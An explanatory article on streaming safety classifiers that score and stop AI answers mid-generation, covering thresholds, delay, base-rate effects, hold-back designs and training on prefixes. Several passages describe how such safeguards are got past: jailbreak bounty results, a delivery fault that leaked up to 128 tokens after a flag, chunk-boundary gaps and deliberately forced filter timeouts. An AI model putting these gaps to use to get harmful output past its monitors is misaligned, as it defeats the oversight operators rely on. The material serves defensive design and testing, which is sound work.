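# How long an AI output classifier should wait before it blocks: thresholds, delay and error rates

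## What a streaming classifier decides

A streaming classifier is a program that scores an AI model's answer for harm while the model is still writing it, and that can stop the answer partway. Anthropic has built such classifiers to guard its Claude models, Amazon and Microsoft include filters for streamed answers in their cloud services, and other groups have released classifiers that anyone can download. Their definitions of harm differ. Anthropic's published systems check for answers that help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Microsoft's filter has categories for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

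Streaming classifiers exist because language models write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and chat services usually show the words as they arrive. A classifier that needed the complete answer would reach its verdict after the user had read it, unless the service held the whole answer back and gave up live display. Checking only the user's request is quick but crude. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, put about 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models, and at least 93% of the answers to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Part of that gap comes from definitions, since some of the labels mark attempts to override a model's instructions, not requests for anything dangerous. An innocent request can also lead to a harmful answer. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard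 2.0*, describe a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns, several paragraphs in, into a synthesis route. So the classifier has to check the answer itself, and at any moment it has only the prefix, the part written so far.

### One answer, token by token

Suppose a user asks that pesticide question. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a setup in which the prompt goes to the model and the guard at the same time, and the surrounding software can end the conversation at that point. If it does not, the model writes its first token and the guard receives it immediately. Qwen3Guard labels each token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. Most classifiers instead return a score for how likely the text is to be harmful, either as a probability or as a logit (the logarithm of the odds). HaloGuard 2.0, a small open guard, produces a new probability after every token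 of the answer.

The software then compares the score with a threshold, the level above which the system acts. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper, stops the stream as soon as one token's score exceeds the threshold. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) instead ends the answer only after it has judged a set number of tokens harmful. HaloGuard 2.0 acts on a single score of at least 0.975 or on two consecutive scores of at least 0.70, so it would act on a run of 0.10, 0.72, 0.75 but not on 0.10, 0.90, 0.30.

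While the scores stay low, the text goes to the user's screen, or into a short queue if the service holds some of it back. When they rise far enough, the service can cut the answer off or have the exchange (the prompt and its answer) checked again. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that runs a second check. A probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it guards, checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The whole system refuses 0.05% of traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges it escalates. Lenin and colleagues leave the action to the application's developer, who may stop the stream, replace the remainder with something safe, or let the answer finish and send it for review. Unless the answer has been stopped, the service repeats the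 comparison when the next token arrives.

### Three meanings of waiting

A classifier's "wait" can mean that it reads more text before acting, that the service withholds text from the user, or that the score takes time to compute. Operators can change each of these independently.

In this example, a model writes 50 tokens a second, and its answer has 100 harmless tokens followed by harmful ones. The stopping rule fires once the classifier has read 20 harmful tokens, or 120 tokens in total. Computing the score takes 20 milliseconds, during which the model writes one more token. The service shows each token as soon as it is written, so the user has seen 121 tokens, including 21 harmful ones, when the stream stops. In the table, one setting changes at a time.

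| Change | Prefix read before acting | Text withheld | Time to compute a score | Harmful tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 tokens | none | 20 ms | 21 |
| Rule acts on less evidence | 110 tokens | none | 20 ms | 11 |
| Service withholds text | 120 tokens | 30 tokens | 20 ms | 0 |
| Slower classifier | 120 tokens | none | 200 ms | 30 |

Acting on less evidence will stop more harmless answers. Withholding 30 tokens stops no extra answers, but it delays every user's text by 0.6 seconds.

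Commercial services already let customers choose, as a separate setting, whether to withhold text until it has been scanned. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon's cloud service. The default mode scans each chunk of text before the user gets it, while the asynchronous mode sends chunks at once, scans them in the background and blocks only what comes after a violation. AWS credits the default mode with better accuracy, but it uses the word loosely. The advantage it describes comes from scanning text before showing it, and it mentions no change in how the filter judges a chunk. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the same choice, with the asynchronous mode giving a warning within about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 English words, of the offending text. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets a default interval of 50 characters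 between checks, and a longer interval means larger chunks and fewer checks.

A classifier can detect harmful text without stopping it from reaching the user, as Sharma and colleagues found by accident. They had invited 405 people to try to break a guarded model, and one report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly any question in a field. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

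HaloGuard 2.0 scores one token while the model writes the next, so it adds delay only if its step takes longer than the model's. Lenin and colleagues measured 22.2 milliseconds a step for a single answer and 23.7 milliseconds for 64 answers at once. Their headline figure of 0.37 milliseconds per token is 23.7 divided by 64, which measures how much hardware each answer uses. Each of the 64 users still depends on a 23.7-millisecond step, so the classifier would fall behind if the model wrote each answer at more than about 42 tokens a second. The researchers did not apply every available optimisation and expect that a single stream could run substantially faster.

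A probe adds almost no computing delay, because it reuses numbers that the model has already computed. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. But they designed their probe to act only after a stretch of suspicious text, so that one odd token cannot trigger it. They trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens, and in use it keeps a running average.

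### Two errors, and how rare harm is

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless answers it acts on, and its miss rate is the share of harmful answers it fails to act on. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives.

The ROC curve shows that trade. Each point on it is a possible threshold, with the share of harmless answers stopped on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful answers caught on the vertical axis. A threshold above every possible score stops nothing and puts the system in the bottom left corner, while a threshold of zero stops everything and puts it in the top right. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, so catching more harm at the same false positive rate requires better scores. For given evidence, the best possible curve comes from ranking answers by their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable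 the text is if the answer is harmful than if it is harmless. An early Anthropic prototype sat far to the right. Sharma and colleagues had prioritized robustness in its design and thresholds, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

Both axes of the curve are shares within a class, so the curve doesn't show the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. The base rate largely determines precision, the share of stops that are correct.

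Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, or 100 a day. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful exchanges stops 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, it also stops about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges. Of the roughly 5,095 exchanges it stops, under 2% are harmful.

Written out, with b for the base rate, c for the share of harmful exchanges caught and f for the false positive rate:

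precision = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 16%, as would a base rate ten times higher. For half of the stops to be correct, the classifier could wrongly stop only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges.

The base rate and the 95% in this example are assumptions. The 0.05% comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who ran their system in shadow deployment (on live traffic, without acting on it) for a month from 1 December 2025. They measured the share of all queries that the system flagged, correctly or not. When harm is this rare, that share is a rough upper limit on the false positive rate, though it doesn't measure the rate directly.

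A classifier can be good even if its precision is only 2%. After a stop, the chance that the exchange was harmful rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 54, and the classifier wrongly stops only one harmless exchange in 2,000. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The low precision does limit what an operator can infer from a stop, because on these numbers an account that has triggered one is still almost certainly innocent.

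Test results can hide this problem because test sets contain a far larger share of harmful content than real traffic does. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, and tested it on complete answers, of which 3.56% were harmful. It caught 87.6% of the harmful answers, and 74.9% of its alarms were correct, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.1%. At the same error rates, on the service with 10 million exchanges a day, the classifier would stop about 108,000 harmless exchanges a day to catch 88 harmful ones, so fewer than one stop in a thousand would be correct. Even 3.56% is low for a test set in this field. In the six English test sets that Lenin and colleagues use, the harmful share ranges from 16.7% to 57.4%.

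Error rates also depend on the test data, so a miss rate means little unless the dataset is named. With one fixed rule, HaloGuard 2.0 misses 6.4% of the harmful answers in XSTest-Response, a set built around prompts that only sound dangerous, and 30.1% of those in WildGuardTest, which mixes adversarial and everyday conversations. The XSTest-Response figure is based on about five missed answers, so the ratio between the two rates is imprecise.

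### Why the decision is lopsided

An ordinary classifier labels a finished item harmful or harmless. A streaming classifier can label an answer harmful at any token, but it can label it harmless only when the answer ends. Until then, letting the answer continue only means reading another token before deciding. Mishra and colleagues describe this procedure as scoring the prefix at a series of checkpoints, stopping at the first one that flags harm, and delivering the full answer if none does. In HaloGuard 2.0, later tokens cannot reverse a harmful verdict.

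A partial response often leaves open whether the full response will be harmful. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. If the system lets this prefix pass and a procedure follows, a later score can still catch it. But nothing corrects the mistake if the system stops a response that would have become a refusal. In live use, stopping also removes the evidence of whether the stop was right, because the model never writes the rest of the response.

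Sharma and colleagues built this one-way property into training. Because a service cannot take back the decision to stop, they came to treat the highest score so far, rather than the latest one, as the classifier's prediction for the answer. That maximum can never fall, so every token gives a harmless answer another chance to cross the threshold. If each token of a harmless answer carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false stop, the false positive rate would be 0.05% for answers of 500 tokens and 0.2% for answers of 2,000 tokens. Real scores are not independent, because neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their text, so the true rate rises more slowly with length. With a fixed threshold and a verdict that cannot be reversed, however, it never falls as the classifier reads further. A false positive rate per token has to be converted into a rate per answer to show how often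 users would have harmless answers blocked.

The service also cannot take back text that it shows the user before reaching a verdict on the answer, which is a reason to stop early. Microsoft advises developers who choose the asynchronous mode to redact text after a late warning, but this only cleans up the display. The user may already have read or copied the text.

The usual error counts don't include when the classifier acts. HaloGuard 2.0's test scores count a harmful answer as caught if the rule fires at any token. Cunningham and colleagues also count an attack as defeated if the classifier flags it at any point while the model is writing, and they note that this may understate how often attacks succeed. In the worked example, the catch rate would be 95% whether all 95 catches came at the first harmful sentence or at the last line of a complete set of instructions. To distinguish these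 cases, we also need to measure the detection delay, which is the number of tokens between the start of the harm and the moment the classifier acts.

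## What errors and delay cost, and how much text to hold back

Before a stopping rule can favour early stops over late ones, the operator has to decide how bad wrongful stops and misses are, compared with each other and with what users read or wait through before the system decides. The simplest starting point is a single decision in which time plays no part.

### The cut-off for a single look

Suppose a classifier gets one look at an answer, after which the service must stop the answer or let it run. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for such choices: work out the expected cost of each option from the probability of each class, and take the cheaper one. Let p be the probability that the answer is harmful, c_FP the cost of stopping a harmless answer and c_FN the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing for now. Stopping has an expected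 cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because it is a mistake only if the answer is harmless. Letting the answer run has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Stopping is cheaper when

p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful stop, the cut-off is a 1/1,001 probability that the answer is harmful, or about 0.1%. The service should then stop even an answer that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Only how bad the two errors are relative to each other matters, so the operator doesn't have to put a money value on either.

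The operator still has to judge how many times worse a miss is than a wrongful stop. A wrongful stop wastes the user's time and may lose a customer, and Microsoft charges its customers for the tokens that the model wrote before the filter acted. The harm from a miss ranges from an insult to help with a weapon. An operator who sets a limit on false alarms instead has still chosen a ratio implicitly. On the service with 10 million exchanges a day, the classifier wrongly stopped about 5,000 harmless exchanges to catch 95 harmful ones, so it is better than no classifier if a miss is at least 53 times as bad as a wrongful stop. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the operator should lower the threshold until the least suspicious answer the classifier stops has a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful.

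The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 1,000 of the answers given a probability of 0.1% are harmful. Raw scores can be far from calibrated. HaloGuard 2.0 acts on a single score of 0.975. If that were the true probability of harm, the threshold would imply that a wrongful stop is 39 times as bad as a miss, and few operators would accept that ratio for weapons instructions. But if the score is calibrated for a test set in which half the answers are harmful, 0.975 means that the text is 39 times more probable in a harmful answer than in a harmless one. In traffic where 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives a probability of only 0.04%, and acting on it implies that a miss is about 2,600 times as bad as a wrongful stop.

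Correct decisions can also have costs. The online textbook chapter *Cost-Sensitive Learning* keeps them in the derivation, with c_TP for a correct stop and c_TN for correctly letting an answer through:

p > (c_FP − c_TN) / ((c_FP − c_TN) + (c_FN − c_TP))

A streaming classifier needs this version because the user may have read some of the harmful text before a correct stop. If a miss costs 1,000 and half of the harm has already happened, a correct stop still costs 500, so it prevents only half of the harm and the threshold doubles to 0.2%. If 99% of the harm has already happened, the threshold rises to 9%. A delay that affects every user adds the same amount to all four costs, so it cancels out and doesn't change the threshold, but it still matters when choosing how to deliver the text.

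### The price of reading on

Research on early classification of time series, such as a run of sensor readings, has a standard way to account for delay. *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020) defines the total cost as the cost of misclassification plus a delay cost that never falls as time passes. The best moment to decide is clear only after the whole series has arrived, which is too late to save any time. The method therefore estimates, at each step, the cost of deciding now and at each later step, and decides now if no later step has a lower estimated cost. That version assumes a series of known length, while *When to Classify Events in Open Times Series?* (2022) covers streams with no fixed end. An AI answer falls between the two because it will end, but its length isn't known in advance.

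*Early Classification of Time Series* (2024) reports a benchmark in which deciding immediately did very well when the penalty for delay was very high, and waiting until the end did very well when there was no penalty. Those tests weighted both kinds of error equally and added the same penalty for each step of delay. Neither assumption suits a streaming classifier, because a miss can do far more harm than a wrongful stop, and releasing more text does harm only if the answer is harmful.

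So let h be the harm that the next stretch of text would do if the answer is harmful. The expected cost of releasing it is p × h, and the service should read on while

(expected cost of deciding now) − (expected cost of deciding later) > p × h

The left side is the value of the extra evidence. The loss from deciding later includes only harm that a later stop could still prevent, because p × h already covers the rest of the harm.

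Suppose p has reached 1%, ten times the cut-off for a single look, and a miss is as bad as 1,000 wrongful stops. Measured in wrongful stops, the expected loss from stopping now is 0.99. After 20 more tokens, the classifier would flag 98% of the harmful answers that get this far and 5% of the harmless ones. If the service releases those tokens and then acts on the flag, the expected loss is 0.05 from wrongful stops, 0.20 from misses and 0.0098 × h from harmful answers that it stops late, where h is the harm done by the 20 tokens. Waiting is therefore better if h is below about 76, or 7.6% of the harm that the complete answer would do.

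This example allows one more check. A real classifier can check again after every token, so waiting also leaves the option of waiting again, which makes it somewhat more attractive than in this example.

The calculation needs a forecast of the harm ahead, which many streaming classifiers don't provide. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) observes that existing ones commonly learn to find the earliest prefix that is already unsafe. Its system, StreamGuard, estimates the expected harmfulness of a prefix's likely continuations. This is closer to what the rule requires, but it doesn't separate out the harm that would come in the next 20 tokens.

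### How harm grows as text comes out

The value of h depends on the kind of harm. The table uses the numbers from the example and changes only how the harm arrives. The last column gives the probability above which the service should stop immediately instead of reading 20 more tokens.

| How the harm arrives | Harm in the next 20 tokens | Expected cost of reading on at p = 1% | Stop immediately if p is above |
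|---|---|---|---|
| All in the next few words | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Evenly over 400 tokens | 50 | 0.74 | 1.4% |
| Only after the text is complete | 0 | 0.25 | 4.5% |

An insult or a private phone number does its harm within a few words. Stopping the output after that achieves almost nothing, so the service has to act on weak evidence or hold the words back. Most missed insults rate far below the 1,000 in the table. If a miss is only five times as bad as a wrongful stop, the cut-off for a single look is 17%, and the service should let a borderline remark through. Private data is a stronger case for holding text back. AWS doesn't support masking of sensitive information in its asynchronous mode, which holds nothing back.

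Each step in a set of harmful instructions adds to the harm. Sharma and colleagues' grading reflects this. They gave an answer points for each key piece of information and compared its score with the average for a model without safeguards. In the bounty programme, an answer counted as a success if it reached half that average.

Sharma and colleagues also built a simple model of how useful partial information is to someone attempting a scientific process. They assume that each step succeeds 95% of the time if the user has full detail, 50% with half the detail and 5% otherwise. The chance of completing a single step therefore rises roughly in proportion to the detail, but the process succeeds only if every step does. They assume that an attacker facing their safeguards gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, which lowers the average chance per step from 95% to 77%.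 That cuts the chance of completing a ten-step process about eightfold, and they put the reduction for 50 steps at around 100,000-fold.

If that model is right, the opening of a long procedure is of little use without the rest, so a classifier can read some of it to gather better evidence before blocking. The researchers call the model illustrative. It treats steps as independent and equally hard, and ignores the chance that a user recovers from a mistake by asking again. A stopping rule based on the model can fail when the user already knows part of the procedure. Someone who has nine of the ten steps needs only the last, so the single paragraph containing that step does all the harm.

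A tool call is an instruction that the model writes for other software to carry out, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It does no harm until the software runs it, so the service can read the whole call before deciding, with one check per call. Above the 4.5% in the table, even 20 clean tokens would leave p above 0.1%, so reading on could not change the decision and there is no reason to wait. This analysis treats each call separately, but an agent can also do damage through a series of calls that each look harmless.

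### Four ways to deliver a checked answer

An operator can also make h smaller by holding text back. The table compares four designs for a 600-token answer from a model that writes 50 tokens a second, with each check taking 0.2 seconds. The comparison covers cases where the classifier eventually catches the harm.

| Design | Delay to the first word | Harmful text the user sees | Failure it invites |
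|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer first | 12.2 seconds | None | Developers turn the check off because it is slow |
| Release checked chunks | 4.2 seconds for 200 tokens, 1.2 seconds for 50 | The start of the harm, if it falls just before a chunk boundary | Harm that spreads across more text than one check covers |
| Stream and cut off | Almost none | Everything up to the stop | Late stops, and faults that let text through after the flag |
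| Stream and retract | Almost none | Everything up to the stop, until the app removes it | The reader or another program has already used the text |

Checking the whole answer gives the classifier the most evidence and lets the service substitute a refusal before the user has seen anything. But the extra evidence may add little. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* read only 18% of an answer's tokens on average and scored above 0.95 on macro F1, which was comparable to checking the full text. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance on harmful and harmless answers. In some answers the harm can start later, as in the pesticide example, and a service that always stopped checking at 18% would miss it.

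Amazon and Microsoft both release checked chunks by default, but chunk sizes vary widely. AWS's default for its agents is a check every 50 characters, or about 54 checks for a 600-token answer. Kong, which makes gateway software that sits between applications and models, uses 50 tokens as the example in its *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*. Kong's software inspects only the user's input unless the customer changes a setting, so an operator could tune the buffer carefully and still leave every answer unchecked.

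NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes the equivalent settings for NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to AI applications. In its example for maximum safety, the toolkit checks each chunk of 300 tokens before the user receives it and carries over 75 tokens from the previous chunk as context. If the model generates 50 tokens a second, the user waits six seconds for the first word, plus the time for the check.

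Even this design can release harmful text. Suppose a classifier needs 20 harmful tokens to recognise harm. If the harm starts within the last 19 tokens of a chunk, the chunk passes and the user sees up to 19 harmful tokens before the next check detects it. When the harm is equally likely to start anywhere, this happens in 9.5% of cases with 200-token chunks and 38% with 50-token chunks. A rolling hold-back avoids the problem by always withholding at least the latest 20 tokens. This delays the output by only a fraction of a second, but it requires a classifier that can check at every token.

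The amount of carried-over context also limits what a classifier can detect. NVIDIA's default is 200 new tokens and 50 old ones, so no check covers more than 250 tokens. If a procedure looks dangerous only when a reader combines two passages 400 tokens apart, no check will contain both. Larger chunks help, and so does a classifier that keeps the whole prefix in memory.

Once a developer turns on streaming checks, NVIDIA's toolkit, unlike Amazon's and Microsoft's, by default sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the check fails, the toolkit ends the stream, but by then the user may have received all 200 tokens of the chunk, or about 150 words. The low-latency example cuts the chunk to 50 tokens, or about 38 words. Microsoft's asynchronous mode guarantees that its signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters, so its worst case is close to NVIDIA's default.

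Slow streaming gives developers a reason to prefer these faster modes. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a toolkit for building AI applications, treats Microsoft's slow delivery in big chunks as a fault and includes users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter. The page doesn't mention that this lets unchecked text reach the user. One help page can't show how many developers switch, but Microsoft has made switching easier. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* listed the asynchronous mode as a preview for customers with special approval, and by April 2026 the company offered it to all customers.

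Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and writing assistants, provided the application can remove text it has already displayed. The filter returns the character positions each verdict covers so that the application can find the text to remove. Removing text might spare a reader an offensive passage they haven't reached yet, but it doesn't help if a program has already acted on the text. Microsoft also warns that its copyright commitment to customers might not cover material flagged as protected only after release.

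Any design that waits for a check also needs a rule for when the check fails. According to the October 2024 documentation, Microsoft's service returned the answer unfiltered if the filter was down or couldn't finish in time, with an error message that the developer could look for. The cost rule supports this for ordinary traffic. If 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, letting an unchecked answer through has an expected cost of 0.01, compared with almost 1 for blocking it. But this holds only if failures are unrelated to harm. If someone can make the filter time out on purpose, the unchecked answers will no longer be ordinary traffic, and the service should block them.

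### When holding text back is worth the delay

A hold-back delays every answer to protect against a few. Let b be the base rate, c the share of harmful answers that the classifier catches, and h the harm that users would otherwise see before each of those stops. The delay is worth imposing if its cost per answer is less than

b × c × h

With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a catch rate of 95% and stops that come 20 tokens into 400 tokens of instructions, holding back text prevents an average harm per answer of 0.00001 × 0.95 × 50, or about 1/2,100 of a wrongful stop. The 50 is the harm from releasing those 20 tokens, measured in wrongful stops. A hold-back of 0.6 seconds is therefore worthwhile if one wrongful stop is at least as bad as 2,100 such delays, or 21 minutes of waiting. That seems close to break-even, since a user might prefer either losing an answer or waiting that long. Holding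 the whole 600-token answer for 12 seconds would require a wrongful stop to be as bad as seven hours of waiting, unless the full text also led to noticeably better verdicts.

These figures depend heavily on how bad a miss is assumed to be. A miss that helps someone with a weapon that could kill many people might be as bad as 100,000 wrongful stops, rather than 1,000. In that case, the 12-second delay is worthwhile if a wrongful stop is at least as bad as about four minutes of waiting.

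The service could also hold text back only once the score starts to rise, so most users would notice no delay. If an answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the same hold-back prevents an expected harm nearly half as large as that of a wrongful stop. That would justify a delay of several seconds under almost any weighting of delay against harm. But users will already have seen the text released before the score rose, so this approach suits harmful instructions better than insults.

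### Testing what reaches the user

These calculations assume that text stops reaching the user as soon as the system decides to stop it. Sharma and colleagues made the same assumption when they tested whether their classifiers acted early enough. Their system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks. When the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut the text at the first token whose score exceeded the threshold and used a language model to compare what remained with an answer from a model without safeguards. The comparison classified 117 of the truncated answers as harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

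The researchers' conclusion that the classifiers mostly act in time seems fair. But the 117 late stops, which count as successes in a plain block rate, are a sizeable addition to the 330 attempts that the system didn't block at all. The 10,000 attempts also include those that a separate classifier blocked from the request alone, so late stops must make up more than 1.17% of the answers that the system stopped partway.

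The delivery fault in the red-teaming programme let through up to 128 tokens after the flag, about 96 words or a fifth of the average answer in the researchers' sample of Claude.ai traffic. If a set of instructions spreads its harm evenly over 400 tokens, 128 tokens contain 32% of it, while the 20 tokens that the classifier in the example waited to read contain 5%. The fault could therefore do more harm than a stopping rule that waits fairly long before blocking, and testing the classifier's scores would not have revealed it.

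Sharma and colleagues conclude that testers should attack the delivery software as well as the classifier. An operator can do part of this testing without an attacker by setting a test copy of the system to fire on a harmless marker phrase, noting the token at which it fires, and counting how many more tokens reach the user. The test should cover the app and the programming interface separately, since they may handle a stop differently, and it should include heavy load, when a slow check or a long queue could let more text through. The operator should then include any tokens that arrive after the flag when estimating the harm users see before a stop, because a rule that leaves them out will wait too long.

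## Scoring text that is not finished

The cost rules need a probability of harm at every token, but training data usually has one label per answer. A person or a model reads the complete answer and marks it harmful or harmless. The classifier then has to score unlabelled prefixes, and harmful and harmless answers can begin the same way.

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The usual loss for this task, binary cross-entropy, is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the classifier's probability of harm. If the same opening appears in one harmful and one harmless training answer, and the classifier has to predict each answer's label from that opening, the loss is smallest at p = 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues treat this prediction as an error, since the opening itself is harmless. As a forecast of whether the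 full answer will be harmful, 0.5 is correct for the training data, where half of the answers with this opening are harmful, but far too high for live traffic, where almost none are.

A classifier trained only on complete answers can be unreliable when it runs on prefixes. *From Judgment to Interference* reports that a 7-billion-parameter classifier trained this way wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it read them whole, but 36.8% when it ran on each growing prefix. The rate rose partly because unfinished text was unfamiliar to the classifier and partly because it had many more chances to flag each answer.

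### Learning from the label of the whole answer

Sharma and colleagues train on prefixes directly. Their output classifier is a language model with a value head, a small added layer that turns the model's internal state at each token into a single number. For an answer of T tokens with label y, they minimise

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over t = 1 to T of BCE(y, p_t)

where BCE is binary cross-entropy and p_t is the classifier's probability, after t tokens, that the complete answer is harmful. The next-token loss is the ordinary penalty for predicting text badly, and the researchers include it to limit overfitting. The constant λ sets how much it counts.

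At the start of training, p_t comes from the current token alone. By the end it is the running maximum, the highest probability so far. In between, the researchers blend the two:

p_t = (1 − ω) × σ(z_t) + ω × (highest σ(z) up to token t)

Here z_t is the logit from the value head, σ converts a logit to a probability, and ω rises steadily from 0 to 1, reaching 1 three quarters of the way through training. Training doesn't begin with a pure running maximum because that sends a training signal only to the highest-scoring token, which can cause instability.

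The running maximum also reduces the problem of shared openings. Suppose two training answers of 400 tokens, one harmful and one harmless, share their first 20 tokens, and the classifier gives all the shared tokens the same probability p. With per-token scores, each shared token is labeled harmful once and harmless once, so the loss is smallest at p = 0.5. With the running maximum, p is the score at all 400 positions of the harmless answer, as long as no later token scores higher. It is the score at only 20 positions of the harmful answer, because higher scores then replace it. The loss is now smallest at p = 20/420, or about 5%. The benefit shrinks as the shared opening grows, and with 200 shared tokens the best value is 33%.

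Sharma and colleagues used a language model to generate training answers from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, then added translations and paraphrases of those answers. With the resulting output classifier and a second classifier that reads the request, the system refused more than 95% of attack attempts of kinds not included in training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Sharma and colleagues also report that the running maximum improved performance, but these totals don't show how much it contributed.

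For the probe in the later Anthropic system, Cunningham and colleagues changed how much each token counts. They first average the logits over the latest 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed logit s_t, and then weight the loss at each position:

loss = sum over t of w_t × BCE(y, σ(s_t))

w_t = exp(s_t / τ) / (sum of exp(s / τ) over all positions)

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. The researchers set it to 1.

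Suppose a harmful answer has 100 harmless tokens at a smoothed logit of −4, followed by 50 harmful ones at +4. With equal weights, two thirds of the training signal would push the harmless opening towards "harmful". With the exponential weights, the opening gets less than 0.1% of the weight, so the probe can score it as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer of the same length, a single position at +4 among 149 at −4 gets 95% of the weight. Training therefore concentrates on removing that false alarm, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to end the answer. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would bring back the penalty on the harmless opening of a harmful answer, because a confident and correct −4 there would count as much as a +4.

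The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract help with weapons. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. It did better than a separate classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and almost as well as one built on Haiku 4.5 itself. Removing either the averaging or the weighting let more attacks through, and removing both let the most through. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers, even though all of them refused the same share of ordinary conversations.

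### Marking where the harm is

A developer can avoid the shared-opening problem by labelling individual harmful tokens. The Streaming Content Monitor, the system in *From Judgment to Interference*, is trained on FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and answers. The researchers had a language model label each sentence. Within harmful sentences, they labelled content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) as harmful and other words, such as prepositions, as harmless. They chose this rough rule because two more elaborate methods produced unreasonable labels, and they accept that it misses harm that depends on context.

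The monitor trains with three penalties:

loss = α × L_token + (1 − α) × L_answer + β × L_logic

The first two are cross-entropy on the token labels and on the label of the complete answer. The third is

L_logic = −log(1 − a + a × m)

where a is the predicted probability that the complete answer is harmful and m is the highest token score. This penalty is large when the answer as a whole looks harmful but no token does. It disappears when a is 0, whatever the tokens score, so only the token labels discourage false flags in harmless answers. Dropping the logic penalty lowered macro F1 from 97.9 to 92.5 (on a scale of 0 to 100) for the version with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 97.5 to 96.1 for the 7-billion one.

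When the monitor waited for 10 harmful tokens instead of 1, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, but the share of harmful answers it caught fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. The 7-billion-parameter version wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless answers, compared with 36.8% for the shortcut.

The k tokens don't have to be adjacent, however, so false flags accumulate over an answer. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless tokens, a harmless 400-token answer would collect two false flags on average, and a 2,000-token answer ten. This weakness is hard to see on FineHarm because its harmful answers average 416 words and its harmless ones 216, and a counting rule does better when the harmful answers are longer. A service whose longest answers are harmless code or essays should expect worse results.

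Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-by-token version of Qwen3Guard, uses a boundary instead of separate token labels. *Predict, Don't React* reports that the developers find the earliest token at which an answer has become unsafe, then label every prefix before it safe and every later one unsafe or controversial. If a safe answer and an unsafe one share an opening, that opening is therefore labeled safe in both. In use, the system acts after two unsafe judgments in a row. Finding the boundary is resource-intensive, and the result depends on the automated procedure that locates it.

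Operators can count the controversial label as unsafe, in strict mode, or as safe, in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains how the developers produced the label for the version that reads complete text. They trained models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and applied the label to cases on which the models disagreed. Doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive about borderline cases, so an operator can't tell what a score of 0.5 from such a classifier means without checking it against real traffic.

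### Forecasting the rest of the answer

A boundary detector should let "To build a bomb, first you must" pass, because those words give no instructions. StreamGuard, the system in *Predict, Don't React*, should give the same words a high score. Its training target is the expected harm of the finished answer, averaged over ways the text could continue:

V(prefix) = average of J(prefix + continuation)

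where J is the score, from 0 to 1, that an automated judge gives to the completed answer. The researchers estimate this average by sampling. For each chosen prefix they have four open models write four continuations each, and Qwen3Guard in strict mode judges all 16. If 12 are clearly harmful and 4 clearly harmless, the target is 0.75. At the last token they use the answer's actual label. StreamGuard then learns to predict these targets in one step, so it doesn't have to write any continuations while guarding a live answer.

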